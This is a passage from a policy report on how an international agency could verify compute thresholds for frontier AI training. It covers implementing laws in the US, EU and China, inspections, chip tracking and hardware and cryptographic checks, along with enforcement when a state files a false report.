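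The safer method is for Congress to copy the treaty's range of permitted thresholds into the statute and require the Commerce Department to set the threshold within that range by regulation after each Agency vote, so that an American official makes the rule. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the charges and a federal agency makes the decision, which suggests that outside advice is acceptable if officials keep control. But regulations take time and attract lawsuits, and a department that disliked the new threshold might delay adopting it.

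### Bond and Congress's power to carry out a treaty

Congress needs a constitutional basis for any statute. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that a statute carrying out a valid treaty is itself valid, even if Congress could not otherwise have passed it. *Bond v. United States* (2014) seemed likely to test that rule, because prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond under the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. She had put toxic chemicals on property belonging to her husband's lover, according to ASIL.

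Marquette University Law School's *US Supreme Court Review* (2014) explains that the justices avoided the constitutional question. They read the act narrowly and found that Congress had not meant it to cover what the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) calls a "run of the mill" assault. *Holland* is therefore still the law, though three justices wanted to limit Congress's power or the treaty power itself.

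Congress could probably pass a compute act without relying on *Holland*, because it may regulate interstate commerce and a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars is plainly commercial. *Bond* matters more as a guide to drafting, because judges will hesitate to read a treaty statute as intruding on matters that states normally handle unless Congress clearly says so. The act should therefore specify who must report and whether the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois remain in force.

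### Search warrants for foreign inspectors

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises from unreasonable searches, and inspectors usually need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Courts make an exception for a few industries with a long history of close regulation. In 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards), so data centres would probably not qualify.

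The 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires U.S. officials to ask for the owner's consent before an inspection, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. A judge must issue it promptly if an affidavit shows, among other things, that the plant has to report data and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons selected it under the agreed procedures. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning evidence that someone has probably broken the law.

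Routine visits to declared data centres could work under the same rules if they were more frequent. Most chemical plants covered by the act receive at most one routine inspection a year, and a 90-day training run could begin and end between two such visits. Inspecting undeclared sites would be harder, because the model mandate clause would let inspectors in on "reasonable grounds to suspect" hidden compute, a lower standard than probable cause. The Agency's board could therefore order an inspection that the United States had promised to allow, and an American judge could rightly refuse the warrant. The chemical convention allows for such conflicts by letting a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it gives access, and the Agency's treaty would need similar wording.

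Two other provisions would limit a compute inspectorate if Congress copied them. Inspections may not extend to "research data" unless the convention requires it, and the logs needed to verify a run's size are arguably research data. The President can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention has no such exception, so a refusal could be legal under US law and still breach the convention. This conflict is untested because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

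The 1998 act also bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right for the convention's purposes in order to get a federal contract or benefit. If a compute act included the same clause, federal officials could not require a developer to agree in advance to warrantless inspections in order to get a permit or subsidy.

### Trade secrets and compelled reports

American law treats trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for data that a company submitted knowing the government might disclose it. A compute act should therefore list in advance exactly what officials will send to the Agency.

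Under the 1998 act, a firm that loses secrets through an international inspector can sue the United States, which cannot claim immunity. The firm must first give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. If the firm then makes a plausible case that an inspector took or revealed its secrets, the government has to disprove it, according to the U.S. Code. A similar arrangement for AI would reassure developers, but the damages could be much larger for a frontier model than for a chemical process.

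The 1998 act, as codified in the U.S. Code, also shields confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests, but requires officials to pass it to the OPCW as the convention provides. It makes wilful refusal to file a required report unlawful. Even totals can be sensitive, and in the methyl bromide case the EPA withheld the size of the national stockpile while litigation over its disclosure was pending. There are so few frontier developers that a national compute total might reveal one firm's figure, so the compute reporting act should expressly authorise the Agency's yearly totals.

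Companies might also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. But a FLOP total is a plain fact that the firm would give to officials in confidence, so the objection looks weak, though no court has ruled on it. Under settled law, a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, so a firm could not refuse to report a true figure on the ground that it would expose an earlier false one.

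Federal law keeps export information, including reports under the 2026 chip rule, confidential unless the government finds that releasing it is in the national interest. The Agency would therefore need either that finding or a new statute to see the reports. Existing law also leaves unclear how far the Commerce Department can control the remote use of chips already in place. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own powers, although the export statute exempts most rules made under it from ordinary court review. Congress could settle the question by including remote access in the compute act.

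### Who would join for Europe

The European Union can conclude treaties, but only within the powers its members have given it. If an agreement could affect common EU rules, only the Union can conclude it, a principle that dates from a 1971 judgment on road transport. The AI Act already sets common rules on when a provider must notify the Commission about a large model, so the Union could probably accept an international version of that duty without separate ratification by its 27 members. The Commission signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on behalf of the Union alone in September 2024.

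The Agency's treaty would also cover military sites and physical inspections. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act excludes military uses. A treaty covering military sites would probably need ratification by the EU and every member state. The EU's trade agreement with Canada has the same requirement. Most of it has applied provisionally since 2017, but several national parliaments had not approved it seven years later. The Agency's founders could avoid much of this delay by putting civilian declarations in one treaty and inspections in a protocol. They would also have to let a regional organisation join, which the IAEA's Statute does not allow.

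Any member state or main EU institution can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a planned agreement is compatible with the Union's treaties. If the court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot take effect unless it is amended. In 2014 the court blocked the Union's planned accession to the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because outside judges might have ruled on how EU law divides responsibility between the Union and its members. The Agency's tribunal should therefore leave rulings on that division to the EU's own courts.

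The Agency's later decisions would have a stronger legal position in the EU than in the United States. In a 1990 case about a Turkish worker, the European Court of Justice held that decisions of a council set up under an agreement with Turkey were part of Community law, and that individuals could rely on them if they were clear and unconditional. A new threshold set by the Agency could have similar standing, but punishing a company for ignoring it would still require EU legislation. The Commission can already amend the threshold in the AI Act.

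### What the Commission could pass on

The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is lower than the Agency's, so notifications to the Commission would include every run the Agency wanted to know about, provided the developer intended the model for the EU market. If State B were an EU country and the firm planned to sell its model only elsewhere, the AI Act would generally require no notice. The data centre would be easier to find, because EU energy rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance every year, except those used only for defence or civil protection. The 70,000 chips in State B would draw well over a hundred times that amount, though the reports would not show what the chips compute.

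Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but allows it to exchange such information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" with which it has adequate confidentiality arrangements. It is unsettled whether this covers an international organisation. Read literally, it doesn't, because the Agency is not an authority of any country, though a lawyer could argue that the Agency acts for its member countries. The founding treaty could settle the matter by including an express duty to send listed figures to the Agency. That duty would prevail over a narrow reading of Article 78, because agreements that the Union concludes rank above its ordinary legislation.

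### How a treaty takes effect in China

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can ratify important treaties, as it did for the World AI Cooperation Organization. The constitution does not specify a treaty's rank in domestic law. Some statutes give treaties priority in the fields those statutes cover and others do not address the question, so lawyers disagree about whether a general rule exists. The government usually implements regulatory treaties through domestic regulations. For example, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, more than a year before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

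The Agency's treaty would probably need the same treatment. A Chinese developer would answer to a ministry under Chinese regulations, and the Agency would deal with the ministry. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 also requires that carrying out treaties not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. Officials could cite this clause to refuse an inspection, much as an American President could cite the security exception in the 1998 act. Under the Vienna Convention, neither domestic rule would excuse a breach of the treaty.

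### Chinese rules on data and secrets

Several Chinese laws restrict what a company may give to outsiders, and they describe those outsiders differently.

The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to "foreign judicial or law enforcement" bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether this covers the Agency, which would be neither a court nor a police force and would not belong to a foreign state. Chinese officials might still see an inspectorate as a law enforcement body, and a cautious company would ask them before sharing data. Sending "important data" abroad also requires a government security assessment. Since March 2024, companies may assume their data is not "important" unless the authorities have notified them or announced otherwise, so a single notice could make chip counts subject to this assessment.

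China's secrecy rules are less open to dispute. State secrets can include scientific and technological matters, and the Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies them to "institutions, organisations or persons" outside China. That wording almost certainly covers an international organisation based abroad. The government decides what is secret, so it could classify a laboratory's compute figures because the laboratory also worked for the armed forces. An employee who then confirmed those figures to an inspector could go to prison.

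China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data related to controlled goods, including data that someone in China gives to a foreign organisation. A FLOP total is unlikely to count as controlled technology, but the training code or chip designs behind it might. It is also unclear whether an organisation that China belongs to counts as "foreign".

Nearly all these restrictions apply to disclosure without approval, so a government that joined the Agency could lift them. OPCW inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants for decades. China refused for years to let American regulators inspect the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, but agreed in August 2022, when the companies faced removal from American exchanges. Chinese law therefore seems compatible with declarations that pass through a national authority. A duty to report directly to an international body, as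 under Euratom, would be much harder to reconcile with Chinese law, because each conversation between a company and the Agency could need approval.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad AI commitments into specific claims that another country can check. If the Agency asked only whether a run had stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, not as much technical data would have to leave either country.

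### What the implementing laws would need

The table lists provisions that would remove most of these doubts. Some go further than current law strictly requires.

| Subject | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | Act of Congress approving membership, or Senate consent and a separate act | Council decision with the European Parliament's consent, and national ratifications if the treaty covers military sites | Ratification by the Standing Committee |
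| Reporting duty | Binds developers for themselves and their subsidiaries, and operators of large chip clusters | Extends beyond models meant for the EU market and covers data centre operators | State Council regulations that name one responsible authority |
| New thresholds | Commerce Department must set the number within a fixed range, by a deadline | Commission may adopt the Agency's number within the treaty's range | The authority may adopt the Agency's number |
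| Inspections | Administrative warrants for declared sites and probable cause for others | National laws on entry, with access to a court | Advance approval for inspectors and protection for staff who answer them |
| Passing on data | Permission to send listed items to the Agency, and compensation for leaks | The Agency named as a permitted recipient | Standing approval for listed items under the data, secrecy and export laws |

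The treaty should also set a deadline for these laws to take effect. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and American companies filed their first full declarations in 2000. The Agency's founders could prevent such a delay by letting a country ratify only once its reporting law is in force.

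## How reports could be checked and data centres inspected

With double reporting, State A would report to the Agency a total of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the example run, and State B would report 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the part on its territory. Both figures would come from companies that might want to understate them. Scientific advisers to the UN observed in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight. The Agency would therefore need its own evidence and a legal right to collect it.

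### What a declaration would contain

If a declaration gave only a FLOP total, inspectors would have nothing to measure. It should give the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the running time separately, along with the site's location and power supply. The main entries for the example might look like this.

| Item | Who declares it | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Site | State B | Address, buildings, operator and owner of the chips |
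| Chips | State B | 70,000, with serial numbers and a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each |
| Power capacity | State B | 105 megawatts |
| Links | State B | How the chips connect to each other and to other sites |
| Large customers | State B | The firm, using all 70,000 chips for 90 days |
| Planned run | State A | Dates, sites (including the one in State C), 40% utilisation and 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
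| Finished run | State A | Actual dates, utilisation and FLOP |

The power figure is based on an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. At that rate, the 30,000 chips in State C need 45 megawatts.

The planned figure will rarely match the final one. If the firm achieved 44% utilisation instead of 40%, a run declared honestly would end at 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty should therefore let State A correct its estimate, with an explanation if the difference is large. The declaration doesn't need to describe the model's design, training data or code, and leaving them out would limit the damage from a leak.

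### Correct figures and complete ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides verification into two tasks that correspond closely to correctness and completeness. It splits the second task further, because undeclared computing can happen in a data centre that inspectors already know about or on chips they have never found.

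*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting for known data centres. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify enough of the entries, and the operator then shows that too little chip time remains for a violation.

State B's 70,000 chips provide about 151 million chip-hours in 90 days. At full speed, a second run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 28 million chip-hours, or 18%. If inspectors accounted for more than 82% of the chip-hours, too few would remain for a secret run of that size. The operator could still have lent the remaining time to a run spread over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

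Hidden data centres are harder to check for, because no number of clean inspections can prove that every site has been declared, though finding one undeclared site would disprove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study by Harack and colleagues, lists this problem among the main challenges. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on searching for secret buildings. If inspectors know where all the chips are, an empty hall with a large power supply matters much less.

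### What nuclear inspectors may see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Some, such as satellite observation, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Others need its approval or depend on rules for the hardware. The Agency could buy satellite images without a special clause in its treaty, but it would need a legal basis to enter a building. Nuclear law provides several such bases.

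The IAEA's basic inspection agreement is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude with the agency. The state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare those accounts with the operator's books, count, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. On routine visits they may go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities.

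The IAEA plans these visits to detect the loss of a given amount of material within a given time. For plutonium that could go almost directly into a bomb, its goal has been to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within about a month. The Agency would need a similar goal, but with a deadline shorter than a month. The example run passes 10²⁶ FLOP on day 29, so monthly visits might find an undeclared run only after it had crossed the threshold.

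When the state's information isn't enough, the IAEA can request a special inspection at other places. The state has to agree, although the IAEA's board can declare access essential and urgent. The IAEA has hardly ever used this procedure. In February 1993 it asked to see two sites in North Korea that it suspected held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

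The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model text now in force in more than 140 states, goes further. States that accept it also declare related activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building at a site where they are already working. They may not use these visits to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Away from nuclear sites, they can generally visit only to resolve an open question or an inconsistency.

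Without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA reports only that a state's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. With the protocol and enough evidence, it can report that all the state's nuclear material did. A compute Agency that could visit only declared data centres would likewise be able to draw conclusions only about what states had declared. To judge whether the declarations were complete, it would also need access to chip factories, warehouses and repair shops.

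### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory or under its control, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the Executive Council, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours to stop it because they find the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote.

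The nuclear test-ban treaty reverses this rule, because an inspection under it needs the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of its council. An accused state with enough friends could block that inspection, whereas under the chemical rule it would need almost everyone's help. (The section on treaty proposals compares the voting rules in draft AI treaties.)

The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter, though it must start recording departing vehicles much sooner. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the state agrees to an extension. Five days would probably be too short to remove 70,000 chips unnoticed, but ample time to stop a training run and delete its records. A compute treaty should therefore require operators to file tamper-evident copies of their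 records in advance.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, more likely because governments are afraid to than because the threat deters cheating. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence, faces embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect an accusation in return. Members have suspected one another of breaches and chosen gentler procedures. The Agency's own inspectors should therefore be able to ask the board for an inspection, as the model mandate clause allows, so that no government has to make the accusation.

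### Managed access in a data centre

Under managed access, a state may hide a site's secrets as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. The state may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors some other way. The Additional Protocol similarly lets a state protect commercial secrets, provided inspectors can still give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

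Some of these techniques would transfer easily. Inspectors could count chips with the screens covered, and they wouldn't have to open every rack. If the operator has misdescribed one rack in twenty and inspectors open 60 at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false entry. For a hall that does military work, they could measure its power supply and check the cables that leave it.

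Logging off the computers, however, would keep inspectors from seeing the records of a training run, which are stored on them. Inspectors could instead read the records on a machine that stays in the building, and take away only the FLOP total or a yes-or-no answer on whether it exceeded the threshold. Both sides would have to trust that machine, and establishing such trust is the hardest part of nearly every technical proposal.

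### How ready the technical methods are

Three studies give the most useful estimates, though none involved building or testing a device. Ansari reviewed the published literature on 20 hardware mechanisms and used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Baker and colleagues combined a literature review with 18 expert interviews to describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle work alone. Scher and Thiergart also relied on published work and conversations with experts.

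| Method | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Deployable now | Could start immediately | Not one of the six layers |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Not covered | Likely to be effective | Simple, but of unclear effectiveness |
| Security features inside chips | Need research for treaty use | May not withstand a determined state | Unsolved technical problems |
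| Guard devices attached to chips | Need research | One version possible in under two years | Some versions fit existing chips, the strongest need new hardware |
| Re-running samples of the work | Needs research | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Unsolved technical problems |

The studies agree more than their tone suggests. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because they assume strong political will, and they argue that more physical access can often replace missing technology. Ansari is gloomier because the mechanisms that would help a treaty most, such as meters inside chips, are also the least developed. A government that wanted to start next year would conclude from either study that it should send inspectors.

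### Checks that could begin now

Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. This takes a lot of staff, and a camera can't show what a chip is computing.

Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a chip registry, which would extend the count beyond the data centre by tracking every advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. Ansari judges that such a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Customs data can already help trace shipments. But a registry started today would miss chips already sold unless owners declared them and inspectors checked a sample.

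A chip can also help prove its location. A server sends it a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within five milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, since another device could then answer in its place.

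*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that governments could put in place within about a year. It separates checks on where chips are, who has access to them, and what those people use them for. The American export authority, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks, and Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. The Agency could therefore begin with data that exporting countries had already collected, if their laws let them share it.

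Electricity use provides a separate check. A meter at State B's site should show a load of up to 105 megawatts for three months, and a declaration of 20,000 chips would be hard to reconcile with that load. But climate simulations and other scientific computing also use large amounts of power. According to Ansari, no published study gives a false-alarm rate for power-based detection.

Satellites can be used to look for large buildings, power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, reports that outsiders can detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but cautions that this figure comes from a single analysis based on open sources. Smaller sites may also be detectable. A site of that size would need about 290 days to complete 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the Agency would have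 that long to find it before it reached that total.

Inspectors could also read cloud companies' billing records. Software can guess what kind of work a customer is running from power use and network traffic. In tests that Ansari describes, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The customers in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who were.

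Three of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. A large run involves many employees, who would all have to keep quiet to hide it. How well these layers work therefore depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. The Agency's treaty would have to protect employees who speak to inspectors, including from the secrecy laws described in the last section.

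### Re-running part of a training run

None of these checks measures utilisation, which the Agency needs to turn a chip count into a reliable FLOP total. Workload records could provide this information. During training, the firm would regularly save the model's parameters and a list of the data it had just used. It would then send the Agency a hash of each record, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone alters them.

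Inspectors would later pick some stretches of the training run at random. The firm would produce the records, the inspectors would check them against the hashes, and a trusted computer would repeat the training from one saved point to the next. If the result didn't match the firm's next saved point closely enough, the inspectors would conclude that the records were wrong.

Suppose the firm declared the example run as 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its records contained only that much work. At the 40% utilisation it really achieved, the chips could do the work recorded for each hour in about 17 minutes. Inspectors would then ask what the chips had done for the other 43 minutes. The firm might answer that its software was inefficient, so the Agency would also need good estimates of expected utilisation. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

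Providing a computer that both sides trust is a bigger obstacle, because the firm won't hand its model to a machine that rivals might control, and the other members won't trust results from a machine that the firm controls. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines special-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where computations can run without revealing private data. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

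Some newer designs aim to require less trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, posted on an online forum, proposes tapping the network cables to record data as it moves. Separate machines with no outside connection would later examine a random sample of the records, so the recording equipment would not have to analyse anything secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. This would simplify one of the hardest requirements, but inspectors would still have to check that no cable bypassed the taps.

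### What new hardware would add

In cryptographic attestation, a protected area of a chip uses a key built in at the factory to sign a statement about the code the chip ran. Nvidia's H100 already has such features, which protect cloud customers from one another. Ansari found that the versions reviewed did not cover work spread across many chips, as frontier training always is. They also weren't designed to resist physical attacks by the chip's owner, who is the party inspectors would be checking under a treaty.

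The most direct way for the Agency to check reported compute would be a meter inside each chip that counted FLOP. The H100 has performance counters that can do this, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained it. If work began at the end of 2026, the Agency could rely on the meters between 2032 and 2034, although older chips without them would still be in use.

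Guard devices could arrive sooner, because some versions might attach to existing chips. A secure processor would sit between the chip and its network, compare the traffic with the declared work, and destroy its own keys if anyone opened the case. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. In April 2026, Ansari still considered the technology to be at the research stage.

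No device will withstand a state that has unlimited time and a good laboratory, but Ansari argues that it would be enough if tampering left traces that inspectors could find later, as with the IAEA's seals. A state could defeat a few chips in a laboratory, but defeating thousands would be impractical. A hidden flaw introduced during manufacture would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip at once.

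Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a trusted machine. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a particular answer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on a 400-billion-parameter model, and checking a proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

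FlashProve covers inference, but the Agency needs proofs about training, which may well take more computation to produce. Even with the same overhead, proving the whole 90-day run on the firm's own chips would take almost 18 years. Proving a random 1% of it would take 65 days, so cryptographic proofs would probably have to rely on sampling too.

### The Safe AI Forum's US-China study

*How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how the United States and China would each verify that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Shih and colleagues address this in a study for the Safe AI Forum, published on 24 November 2026. They look for lessons in past cooperation between the two countries, then consider how each could check that the other was keeping its commitments on AI safety.

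The goal "large training runs should be transparent" is too vague to check. It could be replaced with a checkable claim, such as "no run at this site between 1 March and 29 May used more than 10²⁶ FLOP". This claim specifies a place, a period and a quantity, so inspectors would know what evidence could disprove it.

The study discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In State B, oversight could mean inspectors visiting the site and reading its records. A proof could be cryptographic evidence that the run stayed within its declared total. Infrastructure could mean meters or guard devices in the data centre. Using several approaches makes sense because they fail for different reasons. For example, a manager can mislead an inspector, while a flaw in a chip's design would not affect the inspector's count.

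Shih and colleagues also consider how the United States and China could develop verification methods they both trust. Officials in each country would suspect a meter designed in the other. If engineers from both countries had tried to break the device before any treaty depended on it, each government would have its own reasons to believe the readings.

The study is intended as a basis for dialogue, and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. It therefore gives stronger evidence that the two sides could work together on verification than that they could verify a treaty today. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws on three types of nuclear agreement to recommend that states start before the technology is ready. They would develop privacy-preserving methods while also building an incomplete verification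 system, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. For the Agency, this would mean writing the inspection powers into the treaty at the start, even if inspectors could at first do little more than count chips.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The negotiations for a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that summer left underground tests legal.

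*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this dispute to argue that better verification can make an agreement on compute harder to reach. An inspector who checks a training run also learns how quickly a country can assemble chips, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works. The inspected state fears this and restricts access. The restrictions leave doubts, which domestic opponents of the treaty use to demand stricter inspections, and the inspected state becomes more fearful. AI makes the cycle worse because better analysis finds more violations but also extracts more secrets from the same data, including data that inspectors collected years earlier.

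The history partly supports this argument. A few years before 1963, the United States wanted about twenty inspections. It later reduced its demand, partly because new research suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions. Better science therefore brought the two sides much closer, but it could not close the remaining gap of four inspections, which depended on how much risk each government would accept. Even agreement on the number might not have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work.

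Later treaties show that rivals can agree on inspections. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year each. But those inspectors looked at missiles and bombers, which have a single purpose, while a data centre may train a declared model and analyse intelligence on the same day. Daley's comparison with 1963 is therefore closer than one with New START.

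According to Lawfare, privacy-preserving cryptographic techniques let one side run an agreed program on its private data and give the other side a result that it can verify without seeing the data. The United States could then confirm that a Chinese training run had stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP and learn almost nothing else. If this worked at scale, countries could get more assurance without having to expose more information.

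Daley accepts that such a proof can limit what a single exchange reveals. But a series of individually harmless answers can still reveal sensitive information when combined. One yes-or-no answer every 90 days reveals little, while weekly totals over a year would show when a laboratory started its experiments and when its chips failed. Cryptography also cannot determine how much remaining doubt a government should tolerate. A proof covers only the data that someone submits, so it would miss a hidden data centre. The reply therefore addresses the correctness of reports much better than their completeness.

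Daley proposes that inspected states should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls "filterability". He also wants a jointly trusted panel to test possible ways of cheating before politicians debate them. A group of scientific experts spent two decades on comparable work for the test-ban treaty. That would be far too slow for AI. The Agency needs only a few numbers about each run, so it could delete the underlying records as soon as it had checked them, and its treaty should require that.

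### Checking the run in the three states

In State B, the Agency could count the 70,000 chips, read the electricity meter and inspect the operator's records. These checks would provide good evidence of the chips and the dates, but the Agency would still rely largely on the firm's own account of utilisation until inspectors could re-run samples of the work. Without those samples, the Agency could conclude only that the site performed at most 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

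State A may have no chips to inspect, but the firm's headquarters there holds the records for the whole run. Those records matter most if the firm leaves out the work in State C, because comparing the two states' reports would not reveal the omission.

Evidence from the chips in State B could also reveal the omission. Two sites that train the same model have to exchange their results regularly, so network taps in State B should show heavy traffic with an undeclared site. Re-running the work from State B's records would also fail to reproduce the saved parameters, because they would reflect training in State C. An inspection in a member state could therefore reveal computing in a country that inspectors are not allowed to enter. This would not work if the firm had trained a separate model in State C.

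State C has no obligation to give the Agency access. Satellite images might show a building there with 45 megawatts of power and cooling, which would be consistent with export records for 30,000 chips. From this the Agency could calculate that the site performed at most 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. State C's share would be just below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation and above it at 43%. Satellites could not detect that difference, so the Agency would have to ask State A to get the records from the firm.

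## What follows a false report, a leak or an abuse of power

Suppose State A obtains the firm's records and finds that the firm lied about the example run. The firm had reported 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold, and State A had passed that figure to the Agency. The true figure was 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Agency can demand an explanation from State A, find that State A broke the treaty, suspend some of its rights as a member, report it to the UN Security Council and ask other members to act. The Agency has no police and no power over the firm's bank accounts.

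The Agency can also do wrong. An inspector might sell details of the firm's training methods, or the board might order an inspection mainly to embarrass a rival government. The firm might then find no court that could order the Agency to pay compensation or stop.

### From a query to a finding

Most discrepancies should go no further than a request for an explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that doubts another's compliance can ask the executive council to obtain an explanation, and the other member has ten days to give one. In the example, the Agency would ask State A why the declared total implies a utilisation of only 12%. State A might reply that the chips kept failing and provide repair records as evidence.

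If the answer is unconvincing, the board has to decide whether State A has breached the treaty. The IAEA's board can find a breach by a simple majority of those voting, while the chemical weapons body needs two-thirds of its voting members to suspend a member's rights. The Agency could sensibly copy both rules, since a finding alone does little to State A beyond harming its reputation.

The board should not find State A in breach if the firm deceived a careful regulator, unless the state then fails to correct the figure and punish the firm within the time the treaty allows.

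### Iran and the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the board "shall" report non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. But the board has considerable discretion over when to report it, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had been investigating since 2018. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States followed. Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites.

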